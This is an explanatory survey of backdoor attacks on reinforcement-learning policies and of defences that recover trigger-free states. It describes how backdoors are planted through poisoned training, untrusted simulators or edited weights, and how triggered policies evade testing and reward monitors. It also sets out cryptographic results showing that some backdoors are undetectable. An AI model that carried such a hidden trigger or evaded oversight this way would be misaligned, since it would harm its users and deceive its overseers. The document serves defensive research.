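# Recovering true states to defend reinforcement-learning agents against backdoor attacks

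## Backdoored policies and the gap between observed and true states

A backdoored policy is a decision rule, learned by trial and error, that performs well on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a small square of pixels in the corner of a game screen or a printed patch on the floor in front of a robot. The attacker knows the trigger, but the person who runs the policy usually does not know that one exists. Researchers first built such policies for video games in 2019, and by early 2026 they had made them misbehave on physical robots. One family of defences keeps the suspect policy but changes its input. Before the policy acts, a separate program tries to reconstruct the input that the policy would have received without the trigger.

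### Policies, returns and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game player or a robot controller, by rewarding it based on the results of its actions. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function that gives a number for each state and action. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities don't depend on anything that happened before the current state. The model also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1.

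A policy, written π, assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Running it produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

so γ sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of the same reward now; at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.90. As *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, a discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. If no single reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

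The transition rule is random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the return varies from run to run. A policy's value is its expected return, the average over runs, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

### Why people run policies that others trained

Training a good policy takes extensive interaction with the environment, careful reward design and tuning of the learning algorithm. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) gives these demands as the reason practitioners increasingly take ready-made policies from vendors or public repositories. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the extreme case of a user who lacks the resources to train or retrain at all and must use whatever policy is available.

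Ready-made agents are easy to get. The team behind Stable-Baselines3, a popular software library, offers more than 150 trained reinforcement-learning agents on Hugging Face, a site where people share machine-learning models. According to Hugging Face (2026), the site held more than 2 million public models in 2025, and robotics was among its fastest-growing communities. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library for robot learning to which users have contributed hundreds of models. Most of these models were trained to imitate human demonstrations, and users seldom upload ones trained by reinforcement learning. Downloading a stranger's model is therefore routine, but these figures are little help in estimating how many organisations run a downloaded reinforcement-learning policy where a failure would hurt someone.

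An attacker can plant a backdoor at several points along this chain. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) tampered with a small share of the states and rewards during training, a method that later attacks such as SleeperNets and Q-Incept refined. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that the developer of a simulator, the software world in which an agent trains, can plant a backdoor without access to the rewards. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) used an untrusted outside agent, fully trained beforehand, that played against the victim during the victim's training and made only legal moves. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) took a policy that had finished training and edited its network's weights, the numbers it had learned, so even an honestly trained policy can reach its user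 with a backdoor.

### One step of the interaction

Bharti and colleagues also define what happens at each time step when someone deploys a backdoored policy and the attacker is active:

1. The environment is in some true state s.
2. The attacker chooses a change f and adds it, so that the observed state is s + f. Choosing f = 0 means no trigger.
3. The policy receives s + f and returns an action a.
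4. The reward and the next true state follow from s and a.

The attacker can choose f based on everything that has happened so far, and so can wait until a wrong action would be damaging.

A defence by recovery is conceivable because the change f does not appear in step 4. A roadside sticker, for example, does not move the road or the other cars, and it can hurt the passengers only by changing what the driving policy does. The value of a policy π under attack is the expected sum of γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ + f)), where R is the reward function. The states and the reward function are the real ones, and the trigger affects only the policy's input. A defender who could restore s exactly at every step would therefore recover the policy's full clean performance, without knowing what the trigger looks like or which action the attacker wanted.

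The model simplifies by giving the policy the state itself, while a robot gets a camera image and some sensor readings. In practice, the defense therefore tries to recover the image the camera would have delivered without the trigger. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, used a small wheeled robot that steered by a camera and a laser range scanner. Their trigger, a patch on the floor, changed the camera image but not the scanner readings, so the observed state differed from the true state in only one part of the input.

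Second, some triggers are real events. Chen and colleagues discuss backdoors in two-player games that an opponent activates by making a particular series of moves, sometimes over tens or hundreds of time steps. Those moves change s, and the policy observes the change accurately, so a defender has nothing false to remove. Bharti and colleagues exclude such attacks as a different problem, and state recovery in the sense used here does not defend against them.

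### The attacker's two aims

A backdoor has to do harm when its trigger appears and go unnoticed otherwise. Kiourti and colleagues expressed both aims by comparison with a normally trained policy. The backdoored policy should earn about the same expected reward as the normal one in the clean environment, and as little as possible when the trigger is present. They also required the normally trained policy to do about equally well with and without the trigger, because otherwise the attacker has only found an input that disrupts any network trained on that task.

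Rathbun and colleagues define "attack stealth" as the average gap, over states, between the values of the backdoored policy and an honest one in the clean environment. The attacker wants this gap to be near zero. "Attack success" measures how far the policy's action in a triggered state is from the action the attacker chose in advance. A high success rate does not necessarily mean that the victim loses much reward, since the chosen action may be harmless in many states.

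The early experiments met both aims. In *TrojDRL* the attackers tampered with 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and tested the attack on six Atari games. For Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, they counted how many consecutive states passed before the agent lost a life.

| Policy for Breakout | Mean states until a life is lost, trigger present | Mean states until a life is lost, no trigger |
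|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fixed target action, attacker runs the training | 24 | 660 |
| Backdoored, fixed target action, attacker controls only the environment | 26 | 621 |
| Backdoored, random actions | 20 | 741 |
| Normally trained | 723 | 613 |

The long survival times vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations from 364 to 549, so the differences among the figures above 600 are not very meaningful. The drop to between 20 and 26 is far too large to be explained by that variation. Testing these policies on ordinary games would have revealed nothing wrong.

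Physical robots proved harder to attack, at least with the older methods. When Huang and colleagues tested *TrojDRL* on a real robot, it produced the attacker's chosen manoeuvre in only 34.5% of trials, because a fixed pattern that works in simulation is less reliable with a real camera and the changing readings of the robot's other sensor. Huang and colleagues' own attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials. With no patch on the floor, their backdoored policy reached its goal without a collision in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. Rathbun and colleagues transferred backdoored policies from simulation to two real robots. One normally crossed an intersection safely but drove into another robot when the trigger was present. The other was supposed to carry a ball to a table, but it turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball.

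### A toy decision process

In these examples the damage follows quickly. It need not, and Bharti and colleagues constructed a very small decision process to show why.

The states are points in a plane, and every episode starts at a point F on the horizontal axis. There are two actions, left and right, and no chance is involved. Going left from F pays nothing at first, but an agent that then carries on optimally collects a reward of 1 at every later step. Its return is

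0 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Going right from F pays 1 at once and leads to a point G, from which there is nothing more to earn. The return is 1. For any γ above one half, left is the better choice, and the backdoored policy duly goes left at F.

Another point, B, lies directly above F. No sequence of actions in the clean environment leads to B, so the attacker can choose the policy's action there without affecting its ordinary performance, and ordinary testing will not reveal the choice. The attacker chooses "right". At the first step of a deployment, the attacker shifts the observed state upward, so the policy receives B while the true state is F, and it goes right. Since the next state follows from F, the agent arrives at G, where the reward is 1.

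A single triggered step reduces the agent's return from 9 in the clean run to 1, or from 99 to 1 at the higher discount factor. Even if the attacker then stops and the policy receives the true state at every later step, this doesn't help, because the agent is already at G and cannot leave.

At γ = 0.9, the triggered agent's running total leads the clean agent's by 1 to 0 after one action and by 1 to 0.9 after two. The clean agent moves ahead only after the third, with 1.71. A monitor that checked for sudden drops in reward would have recorded an unusually good first step.

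Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where a mistake on one image does not affect the next. In a decision process, each action also affects which states come next, so one wrong action can reduce reward for the rest of the episode, by up to 1/(1 − γ) in total when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A recovery method could restore the true state correctly at 999 steps out of a thousand and still lose nearly all the return because of the one error, or it could be wrong quite often at steps where every action is about equally good and lose almost nothing. Average accuracy in recovering states is therefore a weak guide to the return that a defended policy will earn.

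The example is deliberately extreme, since few real tasks begin with an irreversible choice. In Breakout, the agent lost a life only after about twenty triggered states in a row, which suggests that a player there can often recover from a single bad move. How much one missed trigger matters depends on the task, and a self-driving car is probably closer to the toy process than a video game is.

### Recovery and its rival

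State recovery replaces the observed state with an estimate of the true, trigger-free state before the policy acts. If the estimate is good enough, the policy takes the same action it would have taken without the trigger, and it doesn't need to be retrained.

Bharti and colleagues estimate the true state by projecting the observed one onto a "safe subspace" learned from clean data. Other methods predict it from the previous state and action, or infer which true states fit the history. The main alternative approach leaves the observations alone and checks the policy for a backdoor, then rejects or repairs the policy if it has one. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, every method that repairs the policy by further training needs access to its weights. The projection method of Bharti and colleagues does not need that access, but it does need data from a clean environment that the defender trusts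 to be free of triggers, such as an enclosed track where the defender drives a car for a few days before letting it onto the road.

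## How backdoor attacks differ from state-perturbation attacks

A state-perturbation attack misleads a policy that the defender has trained honestly. After deployment, the attacker makes small, carefully computed changes to what the policy observes. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) traces the idea to 2017, two years before the first backdoored game-playing policies. A survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), counts these changes among the most studied attacks on learned policies. Some methods for recovering true states grew out of research on these attacks. However, most defences against them require control over the training, which the user of a downloaded policy does not have.

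### The perturbation budget

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) gave the standard model of state-perturbation attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added set B(s) for each true state s, containing the observations that the attacker may put in its place. The attacker picks an observation s̃ from B(s) and the policy acts on s̃, but the next state and the reward still depend on s.

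In most experiments B(s) is a ball around the true state,

B_ε(s) = { s̃ : ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε },

where the distance is usually the largest change to any single number in the observation. On a game screen with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 1/255 lets the attacker change every pixel, but each by only one of the 256 brightness levels. The budget represents the attacker's need to avoid detection, or the known error of a sensor. Without any budget the problem can become trivial, since the attacker could simply blind the policy.

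Changes this small can greatly reduce a policy's score if the attacker chooses them well. An ordinary policy for the video game Pong scored 21, the maximum, without an attack, and −21, the minimum, when Zhang and colleagues attacked it with ε = 1/255. Random noise of the same size does far less harm. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, random noise lowered the average reward from 3,168 to 2,915, while the strongest optimised attack within the same size limit lowered it to 734.

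### The attacker's own decision process

Once the defender has fixed a policy π, the attacker faces a decision process too. Its states are the true states, and its "actions" are the observations it can show the policy. Sun and Zheng write its transition rule and reward as

P̃(s′ | s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a | s̃) P(s′ | s, a)

R̃(s, s̃) = −Σₐ π(a | s̃) R(s, a),

with s̃ restricted to B_ε(s) and the discount factor unchanged. To find the chance of reaching s′, the attacker goes through every action a, takes the probability that the policy picks a on receiving s̃, and multiplies it by the chance that a leads from s to s′. The attacker's reward is the agent's expected reward with the sign reversed. The policy has become part of the attacker's environment.

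An attacker can therefore learn an attack with the same algorithms that train agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* by running the policy many times, without access to its weights. The agent they attacked on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, earned a reward of 5,687 when undisturbed, 268 under the best earlier attack, and −872 under the learned attack, because the robot walked the wrong way.

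Defending is harder than attacking, at least in theory. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can compute an optimal attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time. Finding even an approximately optimal defense policy against attacks on observations is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

### The best policy against an attacker who responds

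A defender who trains a policy should expect the attacker to study it before choosing an attack. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower responds to it. Let ω_π be the attacker's best response to the policy π, and let V_{π∘ω_π}(s) be the expected return from state s when π faces that response. Sun and Zheng define a Stackelberg policy π* by the condition

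V_{π*∘ω_{π*}}(s) ≥ V_{π∘ω_π}(s) for every state s and every policy π.

Under a state-perturbation attack, there may be no policy that is best from every state. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state process in which the policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward under attack, because the attacker can make it take the wrong action in every state. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward, because it ignores its observations and the attacker cannot affect it. In the same example, a policy can do better from one state only by doing worse from another, so no policy is best from all three.

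These results concern policies that act only on the current observation. Policies that also use past observations and actions can do better. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues computed such a policy for a small grid world in which the attacker could shift the observed position by one cell, and it almost eliminated the effect of a known, fixed attacker. Computing these policies exactly is feasible only for small problems, so defences for larger ones use approximations.

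### Three ways to train a more robust policy

Early defenders trained the agent on attacked observations so that it would adapt, but this often failed badly. In the 2020 experiments, a Hopper agent that trained under attack half of the time earned a reward of only 174 even when nobody attacked it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, leaving the agent with nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak produces little robustness.

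**Smoothness regularisation (SA-MDP, 2020).** Zhang and colleagues proved that the return an optimal attacker can take away is at most

α · max over s, and over s̃ in B(s), of D(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)),

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy gives to any set of actions in the two cases. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward. Their method accordingly adds a penalty to training whenever a small change in the observation changes the policy's action much. The inequality itself is very loose. At γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1 in size, α is 19,802, although no return can exceed 100, so it guarantees something useful only if the action probabilities shift by less than about 1%. The penalty works much better than this suggests. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, it raised the reward under the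 strongest attack tested from 884 to about 6,074.

A smooth policy can still be fragile if its route passes close to danger. Alternating training (ATLA, 2021) trains an attacker alongside the agent. The two take turns improving, each against a fixed version of the other, and the agent also gets a memory. On Ant, under the strongest attack, the agent earned a reward of 2,511 with the smoothness penalty alone, 716 with ATLA alone, and 3,765 with both. However, training the attacker adds a second learning problem that can be as hard as the first.

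**Worst-case value estimates (WocaR, 2022).** Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoided training an attacker. For each state they estimated the set A_adv(s, π) of actions that some observation in the ball could make the policy take. They then learned a pessimistic value Q̲ that satisfies

Q̲(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · min Q̲(s′, a′) ], with a′ ranging over A_adv(s′, π),

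and trained the policy to raise this value along with the ordinary one. In the game BankHeist, with ε = 3/255, the resulting agent kept 754 points under the strongest attack, compared with 489 for the smoothness penalty and 102 for an ordinary agent. Training took about 18 hours instead of the 35 that the smoothness penalty needed.

Later work has changed both the defences and the attacks. Sun and Zheng's agent considers every true state that fits its history and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, found that most of the protection comes from applying this rule when the agent acts, and little from using it in training. Other researchers still assume that the perturbed state stays within a fixed distance of the true one, but they set harder goals. *TCRL*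 (2026) trains agents to respect safety limits under attacks whose changes are linked from one step to the next. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) belongs to a line of work that seeks to guarantee a minimum level of performance.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticised the ε-ball itself in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, pointing out that noise inside it can hardly alter what an image shows. At ε = 15/255, for example, a driving scene looks grainy, but the pedestrians are still in place. Their own attack uses an image generator to produce a realistic scene without the pedestrians. This attack cut rewards by more than half in several environments and broke every defence they tested.

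### The two attacks compared

| | State-perturbation attack | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | During deployment, possibly at every step | Before the user receives the policy, then again during deployment to show the trigger |
| Who trained the policy | The defender, or someone the defender trusts | The attacker, or someone whose training or finished weights the attacker altered |
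| What limits the change | Its size, ε | The need to go unnoticed; some theories restrict its direction instead |
| Where the weakness comes from | Accidents of the network or of the task | The attacker planted it |
| Usual aim | The lowest possible return | A chosen action, or failure on cue |
| Can the defender retrain? | Yes, and most defences depend on it | Often not |

*Stop-and-Go* (2020), an early study of backdoors in traffic control, drew the main distinction between the two attacks. A state-perturbation attack feeds bad inputs to a genuine model, while a backdoor attack relies on neurons that the attacker has manipulated. The other differences mostly follow from this one, though several are less sharp than they look in a table.

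A backdoor attacker does not have to keep the change to the observation within a small ball around the true state, as a state-perturbation attacker does, although some backdoors use triggers too faint to see, and these might fit inside such a ball. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), stealth means a concealed trigger and a small share of poisoned training data, with no fixed bound on the size of the change. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) allows the trigger to move the observation only along directions that the ordinary states of a well-run agent do not use. Bharti and colleagues' projection defence depends on a restriction of this kind.

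The attackers' aims also overlap. McMahan and colleagues' framework uses the same mathematics for two of them. An attacker who wants the agent to do badly receives −r whenever the agent receives r, and an attacker who wants to steer it receives 1 whenever the agent takes the action that a target policy π† would take, and 0 otherwise. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022) observes that many backdoors simply make the agent fail, but its own attack uses a backdoor to control the victim fully. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor that keeps the agent's reward high but makes it break its safety constraints when the trigger appears, so a defender who watched only the reward would miss it.

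The difference with the largest practical consequences is whether the defender can retrain the policy. SA-MDP, ATLA and WocaR all train a new policy, and they assume that the defender has an untouched environment to train in and knows ε at least roughly. They don't help a user who cannot train, as in Bharti and colleagues' setting. Guo and colleagues allow the user to fine-tune the downloaded policy before deployment, which is less work than training from scratch but starts from the attacker's weights. A user who could run the full robust training would have little reason to download a suspect policy.

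### What the two attacks share

Venkatesh and colleagues point out that a state perturbation, like a trigger, does harm only by changing the action the policy chooses. Recovering the true state exactly would therefore defeat either attack, so a recovery method designed for one is worth trying on the other.

The attacker's decision process described above also applies to backdoor attacks. A backdoored policy is fixed once the user has it, so an attacker with a single trigger f faces the same process but chooses between only two observations at each step, s and s + f. The solution gives the best times to show the trigger. In Bharti and colleagues' toy process, the best plan is to show it once, at the first step.

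The Stackelberg formulation, in which the defender chooses the policy and the attacker responds, is harder to apply to backdoor attacks because the attacker has written the policy before the defender acts. The defender can choose only what defenses to add around that policy, and a worst case over every policy an attacker might have written is hard even to define.

### Why a patch can be harmless to one policy and decisive for another

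If an attacker paints a white 3-by-3 square in a black corner of an 84-by-84-pixel game screen, nine of the 7,056 pixels change by the full range of brightness. The usual measure is the largest change to any pixel, which here is 255 times a budget of 1/255. Yet the total change in brightness is only about a third of what the attacker could make within that budget by shifting every pixel one level. Neither measure determines what the policy will do.

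To see why, suppose a simplified policy scores its best action 0.2 higher than the runner-up, and this margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The weights are about 0.01 in magnitude, some positive and some negative.

- An optimised perturbation moves every pixel by 1/255 in whichever direction reduces the margin. The small effects add up to 7,056 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.28, and the action changes.
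- Random noise within the same budget mostly cancels itself out and typically moves the margin by about 0.002.
- The white square moves the margin by at most 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, even if all nine weights happen to point the same way. The action stays the same.
- If an attacker has trained the policy to give those nine pixels weights of 1 against the best action, the same square moves the margin by 9, and no ordinary screen content is likely to outweigh it.

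Real networks are not weighted sums, but Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout results fit this picture, because the patch ruined only the backdoored policies. Honest training does not teach the policy to connect the corner of the screen with an action, since nothing there helps to predict reward, but poisoned training does. A patch can still harm an honest policy, because an attacker can optimise a patch just as they can optimise faint noise. Liang and colleagues name such patch attacks as a threat that their method does not address.

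For the same reason, robustness inside the ball is no evidence that a policy is free of backdoors. If a defender computed WocaR's set A_adv for a backdoored policy with ε = 1/255, the calculation would not include any screen with the white square, so the policy could look safe. Raising ε enough to cover the square does not help, because that requires ε = 1, and a ball of that size contains every possible screen.

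## Why a worst case is hard to define for a backdoor

Defences against state-perturbation attacks are designed for the most harmful observation within the perturbation budget. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Sun and Zheng write that this approach does not extend to backdoors because "it is difficult to define a worst-case scenario for backdoor attacks". They do not explain why, but the reasons follow from how researchers define triggers, backdoored policies and robust training.

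### A pattern instead of a budget

Sun and Zheng's agent can plan for the worst case because the attacker can move the observation by at most ε. Distance is symmetric, so the true state must lie within ε of whatever the agent receives. Their bound on the agent's loss grows in proportion to ε, so it becomes useless when ε is large.

Definitions of triggers usually contain no such number. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a trigger by a mask, which marks the part of the observation to change, and a pattern, which gives the new content. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) also covers triggers that consist of particular actions over four consecutive time steps, and it is unclear what distance from a true state would mean for these. Rathbun and colleagues require that triggered states never coincide with ordinary ones. This is almost the opposite of a budget, because the trigger has to take the observation outside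 the ordinary states, however far that is. Bharti and colleagues do limit the average length of the observed state vector, but their attacker can still occasionally show a very large trigger.

Some defences work only if the defender knows a limit on how far a trigger can move the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) analysed one such defence, which adds random noise to a classifier's input to drown out the trigger. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it, and the noise needed to drown out that trigger may also ruin the classifier's answers on clean inputs.

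### Policy and trigger chosen together

In Bharti and colleagues' definition, the attacker prepares the policy π† and the trigger f together. The policy must match an optimal policy on the states that the optimal policy visits in the clean environment. On other states, it may behave in any way that satisfies a smoothness condition.

Suppose a defender asks for the lowest return over all such pairs. For each action a, the attacker can reserve one observation that never occurs in the clean environment and write the policy so that it responds to that observation with a. During deployment, the attacker shows whichever observation produces the action it wants. It can then operate the agent by remote control, so

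min over pairs (π†, f) of V(π†, f) = min over all policies π of V(π),

where V(π†, f) is the expected return of π† when the attacker uses f, and V(π) is the expected return of π without an attacker.

Bharti and colleagues' test environment allows this. Their version of the video game Boxing gives the policy 32 bytes of memory, one of which is always zero in ordinary play. That byte has 255 nonzero values, far more than enough to give each of the game's 18 actions its own value, though their attack used only the value 255. The smoothness condition limits the change in action probabilities to L times the change in the observation. But two different byte vectors are at least 1 apart, and the probabilities in two action distributions differ by at most 2 in total, so L = 2 permits any behaviour on these inputs.

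The right-hand side of the equation is the same whichever policy the user downloads. For a car, it is the return of the worst possible driver. It therefore cannot help a user choose between policies.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar obstacle for classifiers. In its game, an attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on a trigger input, and a defender who receives a function and an input must decide whether the input is a trigger. Suppose every function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knows the trigger in advance can start with the function that outputs 1 on the trigger, then move the 1 to a random input. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. In both cases the 1 is at a random place and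 the input is almost certainly somewhere else, so the defender can only guess.

### The worst case for one downloaded policy

A user has only one policy to worry about, and for a fixed policy the worst case does exist. Zhang and colleagues proved that the value of a policy π under the strongest attack is the unique solution of

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

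and that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to it. Without a budget, B(s) contains every possible observation.

Even a defender who could solve this equation would learn little from the answer, because an honest policy may have nearly as bad a worst case as a backdoored one. Ordinary observations can make an honest policy take any action it ever takes. For example, an attacker who can change observations without limit can show an honest driving policy a left-hand bend when the road bends right, and the car will leave the road.

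The search is also enormous. The polynomial-time method of McMahan and colleagues is little help, because its running time grows with the number of possible observations. An 84-by-84 screen with 256 brightness levels can show 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ different images, a number with almost 17,000 digits. If the policy has a memory, the calculation must also track the history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. In a game with 18 actions, an opponent can make 104,976 different sequences of four moves and about 3.6 trillion of ten.

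A cleverer search may not help either. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a backdoor to any classifier with a digital signature scheme, which software uses to prove who sent a message. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm that can only query the backdoored classifier will find even one input on which it differs from the original. For two simple kinds of network, they also proved that no efficient algorithm can tell whether there is a backdoor, even with the weights and the training data. A policy with a fixed list of actions is a classifier of observations, so the result about queries very likely applies to it too.

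Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the threat is more limited when the attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The training procedure has then learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and obtain the rule. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The result is less useful to someone who downloads a policy, because they have usually never seen the trigger and so have no examples of it. The argument also does not cover attackers who edit the finished weights, as Vyas and colleagues did.

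### Robust training needs an honest trainer

Sun and Zheng's agent works out its worst case during training, when it can see the true states. A user who downloads a policy has to trust the seller's claim that it was trained this way, and testing may not be able to verify that claim. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper shows that a dishonest trainer could build a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from a perfectly robust one, even though a slight change to any input could flip its answer.

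In one example, a bank buys a classifier for loan applications. The seller can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Here the triggered input lies within a small ball around the true input, but the bank still cannot find it.

### An illustration with two numbers

In this invented example, a car's policy receives two numbers: the car's position across the lane, from −1 (left edge) to 1 (right edge), and the reading of a spare sensor, which is always 0 in the clean environment. The reward is 1 for steering towards the centre, 0.2 for going straight, and −1 for steering away from the centre. The trigger sets the spare sensor's reading to 3.

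The car is at −0.8, so it should steer right. The attacker shows the trigger, and the observation is (−0.8, 3). Suppose the defender knows all the payoffs and picks the action with the best guaranteed payoff over some set of possible true states.

| True states the defender considers | Ordinary states among them | Best guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers within 0.1 of the observation | None | Undefined |
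| Both numbers within 3 of the observation | All of them | 0.2, by going straight |
| Same position, any spare reading | Only (−0.8, 0) | 1, by steering right |

With the small ball, the defender considers no state that could really occur. The large ball contains the true state, but also positions on the right-hand side of the lane, where steering right would be a mistake. The defender therefore goes straight in every state, whether or not anyone is attacking, and loses 80% of the reward. The set in the last row extends as far as the large ball in the direction of the spare reading, but not at all in the direction that matters for steering. To choose this set, the defender needed to know which way a trigger can move the observation as well as how far.

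### Assumptions that make a worst case possible

A defender who can rule out most triggers can again define a meaningful worst case. Bharti and colleagues do this by allowing only triggers that move the state in directions in which clean states barely vary.

Christiano and colleagues instead require an attack that works for a randomly chosen trigger, which the attacker learns only after fixing the original function. Let δ be the share of inputs on which the altered function may differ from the original. A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if δ is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different functions the class contains. But under cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes practical neural networks. Real attackers choose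 their triggers, so the result for unlimited computing power may be too optimistic about defending against them.

McMahan and colleagues' experiment shows how much a defender can gain from knowing the limits on an attacker. An agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with lava in some cells, and the attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. The ordinary optimal policy gets a reward of 3 without an attack and −100 when the attacker falsifies the agent's observations. A policy that accounts for the two regions passes between them and gets 3 under any attack. Finding such a policy is NP-hard in general because the agent must act without knowing the true state. McMahan and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for many cases where the agent always sees the true state and the attacker can tamper only with other things, such as the agent's actions.

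A direct answer to the problem of joint choice comes from Wei, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*. They treat the choice of policy and trigger as one optimisation problem with two limits:

- **Stealth of the policy.** In the clean environment, the policy must earn at least a share 1 − η of the optimal return.
- **Stealth of the trigger.** The trigger may change the probability of any transition by at most d.

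The attacker picks the pair that maximises its own return within these limits. Wei and colleagues rewrite this as a game between two cooperating players. One player chooses the policy, and the other uses a short memory of partial observations to decide when to use the trigger. For given values of η and d, the worst case over pairs is well defined and is no longer the lowest return any behaviour can produce.

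They tested the method on a robot in a 6-by-6 grid that sometimes slips sideways. With η = 0.2, their policy's return was 13.49 in the clean environment and 1.27 with the trigger. With η = 0, which required the policy to be optimal in the clean environment, the trigger still reduced the return to 7.67. Much of the harm therefore depends on how much lost performance the user would overlook during testing. The trigger was also less subtle than the stated limit of d = 0.2 suggests. At its strongest, it raised the chance of slipping to each side from 0.1 to 0.3, which lowered the chance of the intended move by 0.4, from 0.8 to 0.4.

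The algorithm finds only a local optimum, so a stronger attack may exist. The computed harm is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, but a defender needs an upper bound. State recovery also could not stop this attack, because the trigger changes how the robot moves and leaves the policy's observations accurate.

### A bound borrowed from perturbation attacks

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, tried to bound the harm of a backdoor without defining a budget. Their defence predicts each state from the previous state and action, and gives the policy the prediction when the observation looks wrong. To justify it, they adapt Zhang and colleagues' 2020 inequality for the loss from a perturbation attack. They argue that the inequality carries over because both attacks alter the policy's input and leave the environment's dynamics alone. Their version is

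max over s of [V(s) − V(s\*)] ≤ α · max over s, and over s\* in T(s), of D(π†(·|s), π†(·|s\*)),

where s\* is the triggered state, and α and D mean the same as in the original. The premise is right, but the inequality has two faults.

The left-hand side should subtract the value of the same true state s under attack, as Zhang and colleagues do. It instead subtracts V(s\*), the value of actually being in state s\*. That state may not exist; for example, a game screen with a white square in the corner is not a position in the game. Where s\* does exist, the inequality can be false. For example, if a policy always steps right towards a goal worth 1, s could be one step from the goal and s\* two steps away. The policy acts identically in both states, so the right-hand side is 0, but at γ = 0.99 the left-hand side is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement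 Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) restates the original inequality correctly, with the value under attack taken at s.

Chen and colleagues also never specify T(s), the set of triggered states, and they use the same letter for their dynamics model. Zhang and colleagues' result requires a definite set B(s), which later work such as *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) still defines as an ε-ball. If T(s) contains every trigger that an attacker might use, a working backdoor makes D close to 1, because it is designed to change the agent's action. The bound is then approximately α, which at γ = 0.99 is far larger than any return the agent could earn.

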